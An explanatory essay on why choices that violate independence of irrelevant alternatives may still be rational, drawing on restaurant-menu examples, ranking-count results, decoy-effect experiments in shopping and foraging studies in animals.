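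Baccelli accepts all this but defends IIA more than Sen does. Baccelli looks for a way to describe the options that matches how the polite guests and the reluctant faster see them, and under which their choices satisfy the condition. The faster, for example, wants a menu with enough food on it that refusing it means something, and may choose consistently among menus even when the choices among meals look odd. The cake guest is the clearest case. The guest's choices violate the condition repeatedly if the slices are described by size, but never if they are described by rank, as the largest, the second largest and so on, because the guest always takes the second largest. A guest could still violate the condition under this description by taking the second largest of three slices and the largest of two. But we have to know what the guest is trying to do before we can say that rank is the right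 description.

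## What an observer can conclude from the choices

An observer needs to know a person's beliefs as well as their goals to judge their choices. Kirchsteiger and Puppe's version of the restaurant story shows how difficult beliefs can make this. A woman eats at a different restaurant on each of three evenings in an unfamiliar city. The first offers salmon and steak, and she orders salmon. The second offers salmon and frog's legs, and she orders frog's legs. The third offers frog's legs and steak, and she orders steak.

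No single ranking of the three dishes fits the woman's choices, because she chooses each dish over one of the others and rejects it for the other. But one fixed ranking that separates good steak from bad explains all three evenings: good steak, then frog's legs, then salmon, then bad steak. She takes frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen. The first restaurant doesn't have them, so she expects a bad steak and orders salmon. The second has no steak, so she orders frog's legs, her next choice. The third has both steak and frog's legs, so she expects a good steak and orders it.

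### How small a difference is enough

We can keep the earlier values of 10 for a good steak, 0 for a bad one and 6 for salmon, and add 7 for frog's legs. If p is the chance that the steak is good, she prefers salmon to steak when p is below 0.6, and steak to frog's legs when p is above 0.7. So if p is 0.5 at the first restaurant and 0.8 at the third, she makes the choices in the story. If p is 0.55 at the first and 0.65 at the third, she orders frog's legs on the last evening and there is no cycle.

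A small difference in beliefs between menus therefore doesn't always produce a cycle. Kirchsteiger and Puppe's theorem guarantees only that, however small a limit we set on the difference, some beliefs within that limit do. Their abstract is worded as if any difference would produce a cycle, but the proof doesn't show that.

The proof involves finding beliefs that make the person indifferent between x and y, and also between y and z. A tiny change in those beliefs can then make the person choose either option in each pair. Whichever of x and z the person would pick, such a change can make the other two choices complete a cycle.

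Suppose the woman also thinks there is one chance in seven that the frog's legs will be inedible and worth 0. They are then worth 6 on average, so she is indifferent among all three dishes when p is 0.6. To make the same three choices as before, she now needs only to think slightly worse of the steak when the menu also offers salmon, slightly better of the steak when it also offers frog's legs, and slightly better of the frog's legs when it also offers salmon.

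Every description of a choice leaves something out. When people are close to indifferent between the options, an observer can't safely ignore even a factor with a small influence.

### Relabelling the steaks

The obvious reply is that "good steak" and "bad steak" are different options, so the woman's preferences were never circular. Kirchsteiger and Puppe ask how an observer could know which steak was the good one. Inspecting the meat wouldn't answer this, because her choices depend on what she believes about the steaks. She would order the same way even if the steaks were identical, as long as she believed they differed.

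An experimenter usually has to list the options before seeing any choices. Knowing only the dishes, the experimenter would put "steak" on both menus. After seeing the cycle, the experimenter could split steak into two options, but the only reason would be to remove the cycle. That can't be a good reason if the question is whether the choices are cyclic. Kirchsteiger and Puppe cite Paul Anand's result that any cyclic choices can be redescribed as orderly, and vice versa.

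Their argument is strongest against an observer who knows only what the woman chose. An observer who could also ask her, before she ordered, what she expected of each kitchen would have a reason to treat steak from each kitchen as a separate option, and that reason wouldn't depend on what she ordered.

### Counting the rankings

If an observer may assume that a person's beliefs change with every menu, no choice can be evidence that the person is irrational, not even Morgenbesser's choice in the joke.

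Kalai and colleagues answer this by allowing several rankings but counting them. A collection of rankings explains somebody's choices if each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking in the collection. The fewer rankings it takes to explain the choices, the more convincing the explanation. One ranking is enough for a person who satisfies IIA, but explaining the diner's choices takes two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

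With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. Suppose the person doesn't choose option b from the full menu. Each ranking puts a different one of the other options first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu must be missing some option x, since the person doesn't choose b from the full menu, and the ranking with x first and b second explains the choice.

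Applied to the diner, with salmon as b, this method gives two rankings:

- steak, salmon, snails
- snails, salmon, steak

Two rankings together explain all the diner's choices, although the second puts snails first and he detests them. Two rankings are enough to explain any choices from three dishes. Of the 24 possible ways to choose one dish from each menu, six need one ranking and the other 18, including the diner's, need two. If somebody rolled a die to choose from each menu, there would be a three in four chance that their choices needed two rankings. With three dishes, then, we can't tell from the number of rankings whether somebody had a reason for switching.

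The number of rankings needed to explain a customer's choices becomes informative on longer menus. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with N dishes, the share of choice functions needing fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero as N grows. For 20 dishes, the bound in their proof puts that share below two in a thousand. If two rankings explained a customer's choices from every menu drawn from those 20 dishes, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But an observer is unlikely to see choices from all of the more than one million possible menus.

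Even then, a low number of rankings wouldn't show that the customer was responding to information. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who does what is most moral unless it requires too great a sacrifice, and otherwise does what is best for themselves. Two rankings are also enough to explain this person's choices, but the person learns nothing from the menu.

A high count also does not show that the person has no principle, because a rule that is easy to state can need many rankings. The guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs three rankings for eight slices and ten for a thousand. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale needs more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates, even when we count only menus with an odd number of candidates.

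Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. If they knew that the cake guest was worried about looking greedy, they would include that in the description of the slices, however many rankings it took to explain the choices. They also think the two rankings explain the diner well partly because it is easy to say when each applies. Counting rankings is meant for an observer who knows nothing about the options or the person, and such an observer can conclude little from the choices.

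### Settling the quality of the kitchen

An observer who can control what customers know can test whether they switch to steak because snails on the menu are evidence of good cooking. Suppose a restaurant lets customers taste the steak and the salmon, then gives some of them the short menu and others the long one. The tasting removes that reason to switch, so if the longer menu still makes customers more likely to order steak, there must be another reason. A comparison group that orders without tasting would show how large the effect is when customers don't already know how good the food is.

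The observer only has to make sure that the menu no longer changes what each customer believes, without finding out what those beliefs are. The test would also distinguish the diner from the polite guest, because the guest could know everything about the last apple and still leave it in the basket.

But tasting may do more than inform people. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, describe a long-held view that menus affect choices because people work out their preferences as they choose. On this view, the effects should disappear once preferences are stable. Tasting the dishes could therefore stop customers from switching by helping them decide what they like, even if they had never treated the snails as evidence.

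### What shoppers and animals learn from a menu

Most of the relevant experiments concern shopping. Many study the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option, or decoy, makes a similar but better option more popular. Suppose a shop sells a good, expensive wine and a cheap, mediocre one. It then adds a third that costs more than the good wine and isn't as good, but is better than the cheap one. Few people buy the third wine, but more people may buy the good one.

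The diner's choices violate Luce's axiom about odds and also regularity, a weaker condition under which adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Adding snails takes his chance of ordering steak from zero to one. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts that Luce once thought regularity was the only such condition that no data had violated, but that Huber, Payne and Puto then demonstrated the attraction effect, which violates it.

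Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of such effects comes from information. In a standard experiment that varied the available products, they also asked participants where each product lay on a line from low price and quality to high. They then calculated how far choices should shift if people were only drawing inferences from the products on offer. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories. Because the experiment measured people's inferences without removing them, it can't show what participants would have chosen had they already known where the products lay.

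Sellers can take advantage of these inferences. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, models a market in which some buyers know less than others and can learn something relevant from the range of products. It can then be sensible for them to choose the middle option because it is in the middle, or to be put off by a large selection, though both look like mistakes. A firm may even add an expensive product of excessively high quality, at a loss, to influence what buyers conclude about the rest of the range. A restaurant that put snails on the menu to sell more steak would be doing something similar.

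A menu can also be evidence about how much a quality matters. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when there were many closely spaced alternatives. Their explanation is that a crowded range suggests that other buyers care about small differences, so unsure buyers conclude that they should care too. Similarly, a restaurant customer might learn from a list of six different steaks that the cut is important. Tasting one steak would not teach the customer that, so a thorough version of the test would have to settle how much the cut matters as well as how good the cooking is.

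Animals may have similar reasons to respond to what is on offer. Researchers have seen honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds violate IIA when choosing food. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal can violate IIA while getting as much food as possible over time. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the foods available now are a guide to those available soon, and that some foods take longer to handle than others.

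In a simplified example, a bird can eat a nut, which gives 10 units of energy and takes ten minutes, or a berry, which gives 6 and takes two minutes. If the bird could otherwise expect to find 0.2 units a minute, the nut is worth 8 units after subtracting the food the bird misses while eating, and the berry is worth 5.6. A third food, a seed, gives 3 units, takes two minutes, and grows only where food is plentiful. If seeing the seed means that the bird can expect 0.8 units a minute, the nut is worth only 2, the berry 4.4 and the seed 1.4. The bird should then switch from the nut to the berry, even though it doesn't eat the seed.

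The economist Herbert Gintis found nothing anomalous in the result. He argued in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that there are more than three options, because the modeller should include the chances that each food will appear or disappear. This is redescription again, but it is easier to defend here than in the case of the steaks, because a biologist can measure how often foods come and go before seeing what the animal chooses.

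*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out that the model produces violations of IIA only when options might not be available later. The model therefore predicts that an animal will stop switching if it has learned that the same foods will always be there. Tanya Latty, who has seen slime mould violate IIA, suggested a related experiment to Nature News in which animals would learn to forage for foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

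### Changing what the chooser knows

In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) came fairly close to fixing what people knew before they chose, by showing them the levels of the products' attributes first. This weakened the attraction effect, and also the effects of framing and of drawing attention to particular attributes. The result doesn't distinguish between two explanations. One is that people who already know the range of attributes have less information to gain from a decoy. Carlson and Bond's own explanation is that people formed opinions about the attributes when they first saw them, and these opinions made the menu influence them less.

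Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, instead varied how much people could learn from a decoy. In this part of their experiment, 302 participants made 40 choices among three shapes. Each shape had a price and paid its area minus that price. After every choice, participants saw what all three shapes would have paid.

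In 28 of the rounds, the researchers set for each participant how often the shape with a decoy was also the best one. In the other 12, which they mixed in unmarked, the decoy was equally likely to belong to the best or the second-best shape. They used only these 12 rounds to test for the effect. Participants favoured the shape with a decoy in proportion to how well decoys had predicted the best shape in earlier rounds.

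The 12 test rounds followed the same rules for everyone, so this result is hard to explain unless people learned what a decoy meant. It is good evidence that people can treat an inferior option as the diner treats snails. It doesn't show that they do so in every shop, and Forsgren and colleagues don't claim that it disproves other explanations of the attraction effect.

In real shops, the effect seems to be small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They inferred which wines were on the shelves from other customers' purchases at the same store on the same day, and measured quality by ratings from a wine app. They compared 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was better and the other cheaper. A wine's share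 of purchases rose by roughly 1 per cent when it was both better and cheaper than the average of the remaining wines.

Devine and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depended on customers' past experience, measured by how often those customers bought wine. If menus matter because they inform people, the effect should be weaker among regular buyers, who have less to learn from the shelf. But a weaker effect wouldn't prove this explanation, because regular buyers may pick up their usual bottle without looking at the others.

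### Switches that information does not explain

If the options are gambles with stated prizes and odds, there is no hidden quality to infer from the menu. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, still found an attraction effect in an experiment on such choices, although it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied widely between people. Castillo also found that people give more weight to an attribute when its values on the menu span a wider range. For example, adding a gamble with a very low chance of winning could make people pay more attention to the odds of all the others.

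In *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) used lists of choices to measure 550 participants' willingness to take risks. When they changed the options in the middle of each list, the measured willingness changed too, because people tend to choose something near the middle.

These results are a problem for the view that menus affect choices only by informing people about the options, but menus might still give people other kinds of information. Somebody unsure how much risk is sensible might take the middle of the list as a hint from the experimenter, and somebody who is bad at valuing gambles might find a gamble easier to judge next to a similar one.

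With animals, the chooser's condition can also change. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the idea that a food's value depends on the animal as well as the food. If a bird eats better when three foods are available than when two are, it will be less hungry and might choose differently between the original two, without having learned anything about either. To test for information, an experimenter must therefore keep the animals equally hungry as well as equally informed.

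The diner's reasoning seems least likely in *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms could move towards either of two attractive smells or a neutral liquid, and about twice as many went to the first smell as to the second. When a third smell replaced the liquid, only about 10 per cent of the worms went to it, but about twice as many now went to the second smell as to the first. The researchers trace this reversal to how smells interact inside single sensory neurons. Natural selection could still have favoured such neurons if certain mixtures of smells were a useful guide to food, so identifying the mechanism doesn't show whether the reversal ever benefited the worms.
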